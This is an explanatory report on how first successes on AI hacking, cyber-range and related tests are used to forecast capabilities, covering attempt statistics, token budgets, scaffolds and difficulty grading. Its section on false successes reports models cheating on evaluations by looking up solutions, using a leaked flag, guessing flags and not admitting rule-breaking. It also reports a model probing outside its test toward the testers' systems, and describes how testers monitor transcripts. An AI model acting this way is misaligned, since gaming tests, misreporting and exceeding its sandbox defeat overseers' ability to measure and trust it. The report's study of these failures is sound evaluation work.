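# First success on hacking, persuasion and escape tests as a signal for forecasting AI capabilities

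## What a first success is and what it is said to predict

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first AI system to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Every model AISI had tried before had stalled partway through. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

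A first success is the earliest recorded occasion on which any tested AI system completes a given task under stated conditions. Researchers, companies and governments treat first successes as evidence of what models can do now. They also use them, often without explaining their reasoning, to guess when the same feat will become routine or when criminals will be able to repeat it. People reason in the same way from persuasion tests, in which a model tries to change someone's mind, and from tests of whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Most of the evidence comes from hacking tests, because their tasks have clear end points and testers have run them on successive models for years.

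### How the tests work

The usual hacking test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, in which the solver must recover a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. A program can check the string without a human judge. People also compete at these tasks in events ranging from school contests to professional tournaments, and Anthropic entered its Claude models in several of these events during 2025.

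A CTF tests one skill at a time. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker must chain many steps to reach a goal. AISI's April range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Ranges also allow partial credit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores each attempt by the milestones it reaches.

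Testers often arrange tasks in a task ladder, a set graded from easy to hard, each grade being a rung. AISI's ladder for short hacking tasks has four rungs, which it defines by the experience a person would need. The lowest asks for a technical background and little knowledge of security, the next for one to three years in the field (apprentice), then three to ten years (practitioner) and more than ten (expert). Of the 70 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons over time, only eight sit on the top rung, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

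The "stated conditions" in the definition include the scaffold and the token budget. Models in these tests run inside a scaffold, software that gives them tools, memory and repeated turns. In a 2025 contest for school students, Claude made its slowest progress while a researcher typed the puzzles into a chat window, and did far better once Anthropic gave it direct use of a computer with standard security software. The token budget limits how much text, counted in word fragments (tokens), a model may read and write in one attempt. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens when it compares models over time on short tasks, and up to 100 million on ranges, where it expects recent models would do better with more.

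The version of the model matters as well. A checkpoint is a saved version from one moment in a model's training, and two checkpoints of the same model can differ widely. After its April report AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. That one finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 it finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which had defeated the older one, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

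### Scores, thresholds and incidents

A first success records the best that any model has done, which can be far better than a model's usual performance, as measured by an average score. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete a hacking task at expert level, the highest difficulty level. At that time models completed tasks at apprentice level, the second-lowest, only half the time on average, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

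AI companies also set danger thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to stricter safeguards. OpenAI's top level for hacking, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A first success may inform the judgement of whether a model has reached a threshold, but does not settle it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI relied on internal evaluations and expert assessments to conclude that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

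An incident, unlike a first success, happens outside the test. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. No model had to reach a new level on a test to do this, so a record of first successes will miss some of the events people most want to foresee.

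### Three clocks

A first success can be dated in three ways. The first is by model scale, meaning the amount of computation used in training, which tells us how large a training run must be before the ability appears. The second is by training step, which tells us at which checkpoint in a single run the model began to succeed. The third is by the calendar date on which a company released the model.

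The most useful way to express when a first success will occur depends on who is using the forecast. A company planning a larger model needs to know the model scale. Engineers in the middle of a training run need to know the training step, since they can still stop the run. A hospital that has to replace old software needs the month and year.

Almost all public data on first successes is organized by calendar date. Developers of the strongest models keep the parameters private, give outsiders access only through their own interface, and seldom publish how much computation a model took. Outside testers usually see one finished or nearly finished version, so they cannot test earlier versions to find the training step at which an ability appeared. AISI therefore compares models by release date and draws trend lines through the best results to date. Its two tests of Mythos Preview give a rare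 public view of change within one model, but AISI did not publish the training steps.

Calendar dates have two weaknesses as data. First, AISI attributes recent progress to better algorithms, more and better training data, more computation and better scaffolds, and a trend by date cannot separate these causes. If one of them slows, the trend changes without warning. Second, the dates are less exact than they look. A model can only pass a test that already exists, and AISI took five months to build its hardest range, Zero Energy. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it from 10 to 13 November 2026, before the model's release, and published the result on 1 December. OpenAI had announced its worries about Astra almost four months earlier. A first success therefore shows only that the capability emerged at some point after the last model to fail.

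### Four things to predict

The most immediate thing a first success is said to predict is reliable success on the same task. This took a while on The Last Ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, reports that by the summer of 2026 the best closed models finished it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Reliable success came immediately on Zero Energy, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved that range in all 12 of its runs and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

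A forecaster may instead want to predict the date of the first success on the next harder test, such as when a model will breach a better defended network after one has breached a weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The first successes on the two were about seven months apart, but one interval is not enough to estimate a rate.

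Defenders particularly want to know when open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will manage the same thing, because the developer cannot withdraw such a model or watch how people use it once it is released. This delay is called the open-weight lag. AISI treats it as preparation time and put it at four to seven months in mid-2026. The lag looks shorter when measured by first success than by average score. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was released a little over three months after Mythos Preview was announced, and it finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. On average, though, it reached only step 17, about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months before Kimi K3. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

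The most distant target is real-world harm or use, which is what makes the other targets important. The evidence from 2026 is hard to interpret. Martin noted that by late September nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of security fixes that software makers were issuing. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but added that none of the weaknesses under attack were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This rise came after the successes of April, but the sequence alone is weak support for the forecast, because attackers who exploit familiar weaknesses with cheap open models may not need much of the ability that those tests measured.

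### The inference in five premises

Written out in full, the step from a first success to a forecast rests on these claims:

1. Testers can put a date on the success.
2. The rungs stand in the same order of difficulty for models as for people.
3. Ability grows regularly enough between rungs for progress so far to indicate when the next one will fall.
4. The signal comes before the thing it predicts.
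5. Success on the test carries over to the world.

Not every forecast needs all five. A forecast of reliable success on the same task doesn't need the order of the rungs or any link to the real world. A forecast of real attacks on well-defended companies needs all five, and is only as reliable as the weakest of them.

A first success can't reliably date a capability if the date changes with the test settings while the model stays the same. There is some evidence that this happens. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, solved five of AISI's six longest short-suite tasks on every attempt under the cap of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the cap. Faults in the test cause a similar problem. A networking error in Zero Energy gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*), so the task they completed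 was somewhat easier than intended.

Frequent cases of models passing hard tasks while failing easier ones would count against a shared order of difficulty. AISI acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard. Anthropic saw an example in a 2025 contest where Claude had to defend a network. One server played an aquarium animation to anyone who logged on, and the text pictures of fish filled Claude's working memory until it lost track of what it was doing. Yet in the puzzle contests Claude usually struggled where other entrants did. In one of them it missed only one challenge out of 20, the one that the fewest human teams had solved (about 14%). The order of difficulty for people therefore seems to be a fair guide to the order for models, with some odd exceptions. That makes it good enough for forecasting a trend but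 risky for forecasting performance on one particular task.

Forecasts that assume regular growth can miss a sudden jump in capability. AISI estimates the length of task, in human expert time, that the best models complete with a stated probability, and how quickly that length doubles. It estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well past both trends, and AISI could not say whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. A forecast based on either estimate would have predicted the two models' results later than they came.

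The premise about timing can fail in two ways. First, the warning may arrive together with the event, leaving no lead time (the interval between a signal and what it warns of). The first success on Zero Energy, for example, gave no advance notice of reliable success. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Second, the warning may be a false alarm, meaning that no event follows it. False alarms are hard to identify so far because AISI's first expert-level successes date only from 2025, and a predicted harm that hasn't happened yet may still come.

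A model that succeeded on the range but failed against a comparable real network would be evidence that range results overstate real-world ability. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond, and it was a small network without real users, as Zorz pointed out. Most organisations' systems are quite different. Range results can also understate ability, since AISI thought that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could each have improved the models' results.

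### Why watch first successes at all

First successes are easy to understand. A minister or a hospital director can grasp that a model broke into a simulated company network without help. Few people outside the field would know how to interpret the same progress in April 2026 as an average, which rose from 16 steps for the previous best model to 22 for Mythos Preview.

A first success is also hard to dismiss, because one valid completion refutes the claim that models cannot do the task, whatever their average score. It can also show progress at the frontier that broader measures may miss. AISI's suite of short tasks is close to saturation, the point at which models solve nearly everything and the test no longer tells them apart. Without the token cap, AISI can no longer calculate how long a task the best models can handle. A harder task that no model has yet finished can still show progress.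 Governments respond to such results. When AISI published the Zero Energy findings, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

The objection is that a first success is one noisy event selected from a great many. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. If that attempt had failed, the public record would show that the model had never breached the network, even though the model would have been the same. The selection matters as much as the noise. By late 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced systems, usually with ten attempts at each task, and the first success is whichever attempt succeeds earliest. More models, more attempts and larger budgets will all make first successes come earlier, even if the models do not improve.

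This makes the date a poor point from which to measure a trend, even though the success is real. Forecasting from it also requires knowing about the failures, including how many attempts there were, on what budget, and which models had already been tested.

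## When one success in several attempts counts

A model may fail a hacking task on one attempt and solve it on another under the same conditions. Language models generate text partly at random, and a small early difference can change the rest of a long attempt. Testers therefore repeat each task and count the successes. Whether they see a first success depends partly on the number of attempts, the token budget and the scaffold.

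### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, ten attempts produce at least one success 40% of the time, and a tester would need 59 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing one.

Allowing several attempts can make the recorded date of a first success earlier. Suppose a developer releases a model every two months, and the success rate on some task doubles with each release, from 1% for the first model to 32% for the sixth. A tester who gives each model one attempt won't have an even chance of having recorded a success until the sixth model. A tester who gives each model ten attempts reaches that point with the third, so the two dates are typically six months apart. If the success rate had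 instead jumped from almost nothing to almost 100% between two releases, both testers would probably have recorded the same date. First successes are therefore easier to date when ability rises abruptly than when it rises gradually.

By the same formula, a model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Ten failures therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 26%, and five failures rule out only rates above 45%.

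Some of the failures that preceded the first completion of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, rest on similarly little testing. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 ten attempts each at the full budget of 100 million tokens, but gave several earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, only five. It stopped Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o at 10 million tokens. Even so, more testing would probably not have produced a much earlier first completion, because the next best model after Mythos Preview completed only half of the 32 steps on average.

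### What ten attempts can tell apart

A 95% confidence interval is the range of true success rates that fit an observed count reasonably well. The intervals below use the standard exact method for counts (Clopper-Pearson), which splits the 5% risk of error between the two ends of the range.

| Result | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
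| Mythos Preview, older checkpoint, on The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, on The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| A model that fails every time (hypothetical) | 0 of 12 | 0% to 26% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

In twenty attempts between them, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the range 6 times and the older one 3 times, but their intervals mostly overlap. If the two checkpoints were equally able, chance alone would split nine completions at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

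The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while the older one never completed it. This is better evidence of improvement, but it is not conclusive. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts and was equally able, there would still be about a one in ten chance that all three completions came from the newer one.

Small counts can also change between publications. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In a later post, AISI reported 3 of 10 without explaining the change. The difference hardly matters because the intervals are so wide.

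On Zero Energy, however, the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to blame on luck. GPT-6.2 Astra's interval starts at 74%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and its interval would end at 26% after 12 failures, or at 52% after only five, which is still well below 74%.

### What larger samples add

Few testers can run thousands of attempts at a long hacking task, but researchers have done so with shorter problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics and programming problems. They measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once.

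To estimate coverage for k attempts, they ran a larger number of attempts, N, and counted the correct ones, C. The chance that k attempts drawn at random from the N include a success is 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k), where "a choose b" means the number of ways to pick b things from a. For Kimi K3's one completion in ten attempts, the formula gives 50% when k is 5, so the testers would have had an even chance of missing the success if they had stopped after five attempts.

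On a set of real software faults, one open-weight model solved 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250. This gain is large, but much smaller than the simple formula predicts. If every fault had been equally hard, with a 15.9% chance of success per attempt, 20 attempts would have solved 97% of them. The model must therefore have solved some faults easily and had almost no chance at others. Extra attempts help most on tasks in between, so a tester can't use a model's average success rate to calculate when it will solve the hardest task in a set.

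Brown and colleagues found that a small model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% of competition programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. Every model they tested from the Pythia family still solved none with 10,000 attempts. Ten thousand failures at one problem put a model's true success rate on it below about 0.03%, which is much stronger evidence that the model can't solve it than ten failures would be.

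In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare events before seeing any. A company may test a model on a few hundred or a few thousand requests before users send it billions. A request that produced no harmful answer in the test may still have a small chance of producing one. The researchers measured this probability, p, for each request instead of recording only pass or fail, as an ordinary test would.

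The researchers converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and looked at the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, suggests that the highest score should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fitted that line to a small test and extended it. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

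So failures can provide a usable warning if testers record how close each one came to success, but applying this to hacking tasks would be difficult. The method predicts what happens when the same model receives more requests, not how the next model will perform. Most of the experiments also calculated p directly from the probabilities that the model assigned to particular words, which takes little compute for a short answer but is impractical for an attack that runs to millions of tokens. A factor of ten is also a wide margin. In the example of the developer whose models double their success rate, it amounts to more than three releases.

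### How the token budget moves the date

A larger token budget can raise the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but extra attempts don't change it. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, published results from attempts with unusually high limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed and solved some tasks for the first time, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million.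 That would raise the chance of at least one success in ten attempts from 40% to 97%. AISI cautioned that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

More attempts can't always make up for a small token budget per attempt. A tester with 100 million tokens can run one long attempt or forty attempts of 2.5 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the range The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens, so the forty short attempts would almost certainly all fail there. AISI also found that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are usually the ones where people are waiting for a first success. Even at 100 million tokens,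 Mythos Preview's progress on The Last Ones had not levelled off.

Estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a given probability, also depend on its token budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that in a study by Lyptus Research, the 50% horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with a budget of 10 million tokens instead of 2 million.

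Earlier work by the group's founder suggests that the test set-up can make a large difference. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) reported a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models of June 2025, with a doubling time of about five months, and listed the use of single-shot tests as a limitation. At that pace, the horizon should have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, but Lyptus put it at about three hours for the best models of early 2026, even with the smaller budget. The tasks and human timings had also changed, so it is impossible to say how much of this tenfold gap came from testing models less restrictively, but faster progress alone is unlikely to explain it.

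The token budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. AISI found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. Over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. A forecaster who measures the trend on a small token budget will tend to predict the next success later than it happens.

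This does not hold for every kind of task. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Hacking fits that description well. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports a similar contrast within security work. Models did better on CTF tasks with more computing, while their success at investigating alerts for defenders depended more on careful use of tools.

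Larger budgets also weaken the link between a first success and the size of the training run. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times more computation in use to perform as well. The rate varies by task, and larger models keep an advantage on long, hard ones. Even so, a claim that an ability first appears at a certain scale means little unless it includes the budget the testers allowed.

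### Old models with better scaffolds

InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking puzzles, is the clearest historical case of software moving the date. Its creators reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40 of them. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0, and a team using a specialised scaffold called EnIGMA reported 72 of 100. That December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 81 of 85, or 95%, with a fairly simple scaffold.

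Their experiments separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. In the basic scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. With better tools, more turns and time to plan, the same model solved 79 in at most five attempts. Using a newer model, o1-preview, for the planning added only two more. Some tasks had gone uncredited in the basic scaffold because models often found the flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it.

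Part of this rise also came from a change in the set of tasks, though a forecaster who had followed the published scores might have credited most of it to new models. The researchers had removed 15 tasks that they couldn't fairly expect their models to solve, most of them because they relied on websites that no longer existed. If all 72 of EnIGMA's successes were among the remaining 85 tasks, its score on those tasks would have been 85% instead of 72%.

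### When a rare success is enough

Whether a 5% success rate is alarming depends on what each attempt costs. Irregular recommends reporting the expected cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. An attempt at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so a task that a model solves one time in twenty would cost around $200 per success. Irregular's December 2025 post *When Success Rates Mislead* argued that operations costing $100 or even $1,000 remain affordable for many attackers who want to strike at scale. For these attackers, one success in ten attempts may already be a usable capability.

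That reasoning depends on attackers being able to retry freely. A spy who wants to enter a particular system unnoticed may get only one chance before the defenders react, and so needs a high success rate on the first attempt. The attacker must also be able to recognise success. In a capture-the-flag test, finding the flag confirms success immediately, but other tasks have no such check. On one set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that 10,000 attempts included a correct answer for 98.44% of problems, but common automatic methods of choosing among the answers picked the right one only about 41% of the time.

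### Successes that should not count

The arithmetic so far assumes that every recorded success is genuine. Rare mistakes barely change an average score, but they can easily create a false first success. Suppose that no model can solve a task, but 1% of attempts reach the flag by some unintended route. If testers gave 30 models ten attempts each, they would have a 95% chance of recording at least one apparent success.

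Training data can cause false successes, because CTF organisers and players often publish solutions after a contest and a model may have learned them. Turtayev and colleagues became suspicious when one of their models, stuck on a puzzle, produced flags from other puzzles. They asked it to submit flags without doing the work, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns and may have been easy. The researchers concluded that some puzzles had probably been in the training data, but could not tell how much this had raised the scores.

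A model can also find the answer during the test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched records of past tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart. On Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from real competitions, they found that OpenAI's o3 had looked up a solution online in one case and GPT-5 in three. CAISI had also accidentally left a flag in a configuration file, where models found it. In another test, models were supposed to exploit a specific software flaw, but several produced the required effect on the target by other means, and the automatic grader accepted this.

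Models rarely succeeded this way on most of CAISI's tests, but they often tried and failed. On Cybench, every model tried to guess a flag at least once, and none guessed right. AISI found the same tendency in its own hacking tests. Models tried to break the rules in 7.8% (Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

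Faults in the test can cause false failures as well. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a task that was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model kept looking for a solution and set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. If testers had not noticed the fault, they would have kept counting the task as one that no model can do.

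How testers score rule-breaking can affect a result more than any difference between models. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how long a software task models can complete, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts with detected cheating as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because the exclusion removed all the data on several long tasks. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. AISI estimates from METR's results that the horizon on software tasks doubles about every 4.2 months. At that rate, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about 19 months of progress.

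### How testers check

The main safeguard is to read the transcript, the record of what the model did. AISI does this by hand for its published capability results, and has also built an automated monitor to search for rule-breaking on a larger scale. Asking the model cannot replace this check, because in AISI's experiments models did not reliably admit to breaking the rules and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often left out the relevant step.

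CAISI has several AI models review each transcript and pools their verdicts, and people check the cases the models flag. The reviewers became much more reliable once CAISI showed them the intended solution, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. CAISI's hacking tests also now allow access only to software packages and approved websites, and the rules state more clearly what a model may look up. On the test with the specific flaw, a model that achieves the right effect in another way now fails.

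These checks can't guarantee that a success is genuine. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of the successes it has published came from cheating, but it accepts that its monitor may miss cases and that more capable models may find shortcuts that are harder to spot. Publishing the transcripts lets outsiders recheck the results. When users of SWE-bench, a coding test, discovered that models could read later fixes in a project's history, they checked the published records to see which scores this had affected. For tests that have to stay private, CAISI recommends that testers at least publish their settings and explain how they reviewed the results.

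## How task difficulty is graded and whether the order holds

The value of a confirmed success for forecasting depends on how hard the task was. If a model has just solved a task that takes an expert one hour, a forecaster might predict that models will solve two-hour tasks next and eight-hour tasks some time later. That prediction is reasonable only if models solve tasks in roughly the order in which people find them difficult. Testers grade difficulty in several ways, nearly all based on how long people take, how much experience they need, or how hard an expert expects the work to be.

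### Times from competitions

Hacking contests record how quickly people solve each puzzle. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to grade 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. It grades each task by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The tasks cover six types of work, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). The researchers wrote a working solution for every task to confirm that it could be solved. They also divided tasks into subtasks, a series of questions that lead towards the flag that solves the task, so that they could give partial credit.

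Contests also award points for each puzzle, but Zhang and colleagues preferred solve times because organisers set the points before anyone has tried the puzzles. Difficulty labels mean different things in different contests. The researchers judged one task with the highest difficulty rating in a set from a student competition to be comparable to a Cybench task that the fastest team solved in 45 minutes.

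First solve times are also a flawed measure of difficulty. The clock starts when the organisers release a puzzle, whether or not anyone has opened it, so a fairly easy puzzle that every team leaves until the second day will look very hard. Members of a team can split up the work, and the fastest of many teams will be much quicker than a typical professional. Times from different contests may not be comparable either, because the contests attract different teams.

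*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used a measure that avoids some of these problems. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, times participants from when they first open a puzzle's files until they submit the flag, and takes the median. The researchers still had to decide whose times counted as expert. For one large contest, changing the share of top teams they treated as experts also changed their estimate of the length of task that models could handle.

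Recorded times can also include hours when nobody was working. *AIRTBench* (2025), a test in which models attack other AI systems, lists one challenge that took people 1,296.5 hours on average. That is 54 days without a break, so most of it can't have been work. Another took people 41.6 hours on average, though 82% of them solved it, and the models that solved it took 0.4 to 1.4 minutes.

### Timed experts, experience and predictions

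AISI has timed human experts on more than a third of its short hacking tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It reports that the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons over time fall into four experience levels, with 18 technical non-expert, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and 8 expert tasks. Because there are only eight expert tasks, solving one more raises a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

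The time a task takes and the experience it requires are different measures of difficulty. A specialist might finish a task in ten minutes that a beginner couldn't do in a month. Language models have read widely about most specialisms, so they may have little trouble with knowledge that takes a person years to acquire, but still struggle with a long task that needs only basic knowledge. Ranking tasks by experience could therefore produce a different order for models than ranking them by time.

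Irregular uses a scoring system called SOLVE, in which experts rate how hard it is to find and exploit a flaw. The scores are divided into five levels. Tasks at the lowest level, "strawman", only check that a system can follow simple instructions. Irregular says practitioners with limited experience should be able to solve the easy tasks one level up. Leading AI companies had used SOLVE for 18 months when Irregular published *Introducing SOLVE+*, which extends the scoring from single flaws to whole operations.

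FrontierCyber is a set of challenges in which models attack current phones, databases and other real products without any planted flaws. Nobody knows the solutions in advance, so difficulty cannot be graded by timing people on the tasks. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the company instead predicts the difficulty of each challenge before any model attempts it, based on how much access the model starts with, how closely security researchers have already examined the product, what defences it has and how many steps an attack would probably need. Irregular then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite bands. After the tests, it compares its predictions with the models' results and adjusts its grading.

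That adjustment should make the grades more accurate, but it makes the order harder to check later. If testers move a challenge to a higher band because models failed it, the bands will tend to match the models' performance because they were adjusted to fit it. Testing whether anyone could have known the order in advance requires the original predictions.

### From task times to a time horizon

METR turns human times into a single figure for each model with a method from exam design called item response theory. Exam designers needed a way to compare students who had answered different questions. In the usual formula, the chance that someone answers a question correctly is

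P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability, β (beta) is the question's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the chance of success changes with the gap between ability and difficulty. Exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

Exam designers work out how difficult each question is from a table of which students got which questions right. The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes Cybench results in this form, with models in place of students. For example, on one puzzle about an email, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview each score 0.333 and Claude 3 Opus scores 0.

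METR replaced β with the logarithm of t, the time that a human expert needs for the task. A model's ability can then also be expressed as a length of time, h, at which it succeeds half the time. This is its 50% time horizon. With natural logarithms, the formula becomes

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied the same method to hacking. Peters assigned each task a human completion time, ran every model on the tasks, fitted a curve to each model's results, and plotted the 50% horizons against the models' release dates. The slope of that plot gives the doubling time.

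Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 1. Its 80% horizon is the value of t at which P equals 0.8. This happens when t/120 equals 0.25, so the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. With a slope of 2, the square of t/120 must equal 0.25, which gives 60 minutes. The model with the steeper slope is more reliable on tasks shorter than 120 minutes and less reliable on longer ones.

Because each model has its own slope, the ranking of two models can depend on the required reliability. The first model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 1. If a second model has a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 2, its 80% horizon is 45 minutes. It trails the first model at 50% reliability but leads it at 80%. These figures are again illustrative.

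The same curve gives the chance of an early success on a much longer task. The first model, which has a two-hour horizon, has a 10% chance of success when t/120 equals 9, which is a task of 18 hours. If it had that chance on every attempt at every such task, ten attempts at one of them would produce at least one success 65% of the time, so a first success at that length would be quite ordinary. But the same curve would also fit if the model always solved one 18-hour task in ten and never solved the other nine, in which case repeated attempts would not help.

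When exam designers estimate a task's difficulty, β, from the results, a task counts as hard because test-takers fail it. METR replaces β with the time a task takes people, so the curve fits well only if models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. If human time has little to do with a model's success, the fitted slope will be close to zero, and the horizon will mean very little.

### Where the order has held

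The early Cybench results closely fitted a shared order of difficulty. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues gave eight models one attempt at each task, without hints and with at most 15 steps. For 73% of the tasks with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes, at least one model succeeded. No model solved a task with a longer first solve time, and those times ranged up to about 25 hours.

The boundary was less clear when the researchers guided the models through the subtasks. GPT-4o then completed a task with a first solve time of 52 minutes. With three attempts and a more flexible way of using the computer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed one with a time of 2 hours and 3 minutes. First solve time should predict success less well for guided models, because the human teams had no such guidance.

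*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) plotted the first solve time of each Cybench task against the number of models that had solved it. Across 21 model set-ups, 90 of 840 attempts succeeded, and most of the solved tasks again had first solve times below 11 minutes. But models also solved two tasks with first solve times of 42 and 132 minutes. The longer time is 12 times the 11-minute limit from 2024, and a forecaster who expected models to solve tasks in order of first solve time would have predicted that success much later.

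Both studies stopped the models after 15 rounds of action. Such a cap cuts off long tasks first, so it may have caused part of the sharp drop at 11 minutes. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all 40 tasks at the first attempt, so Cybench can no longer show whether the order holds for the strongest models.

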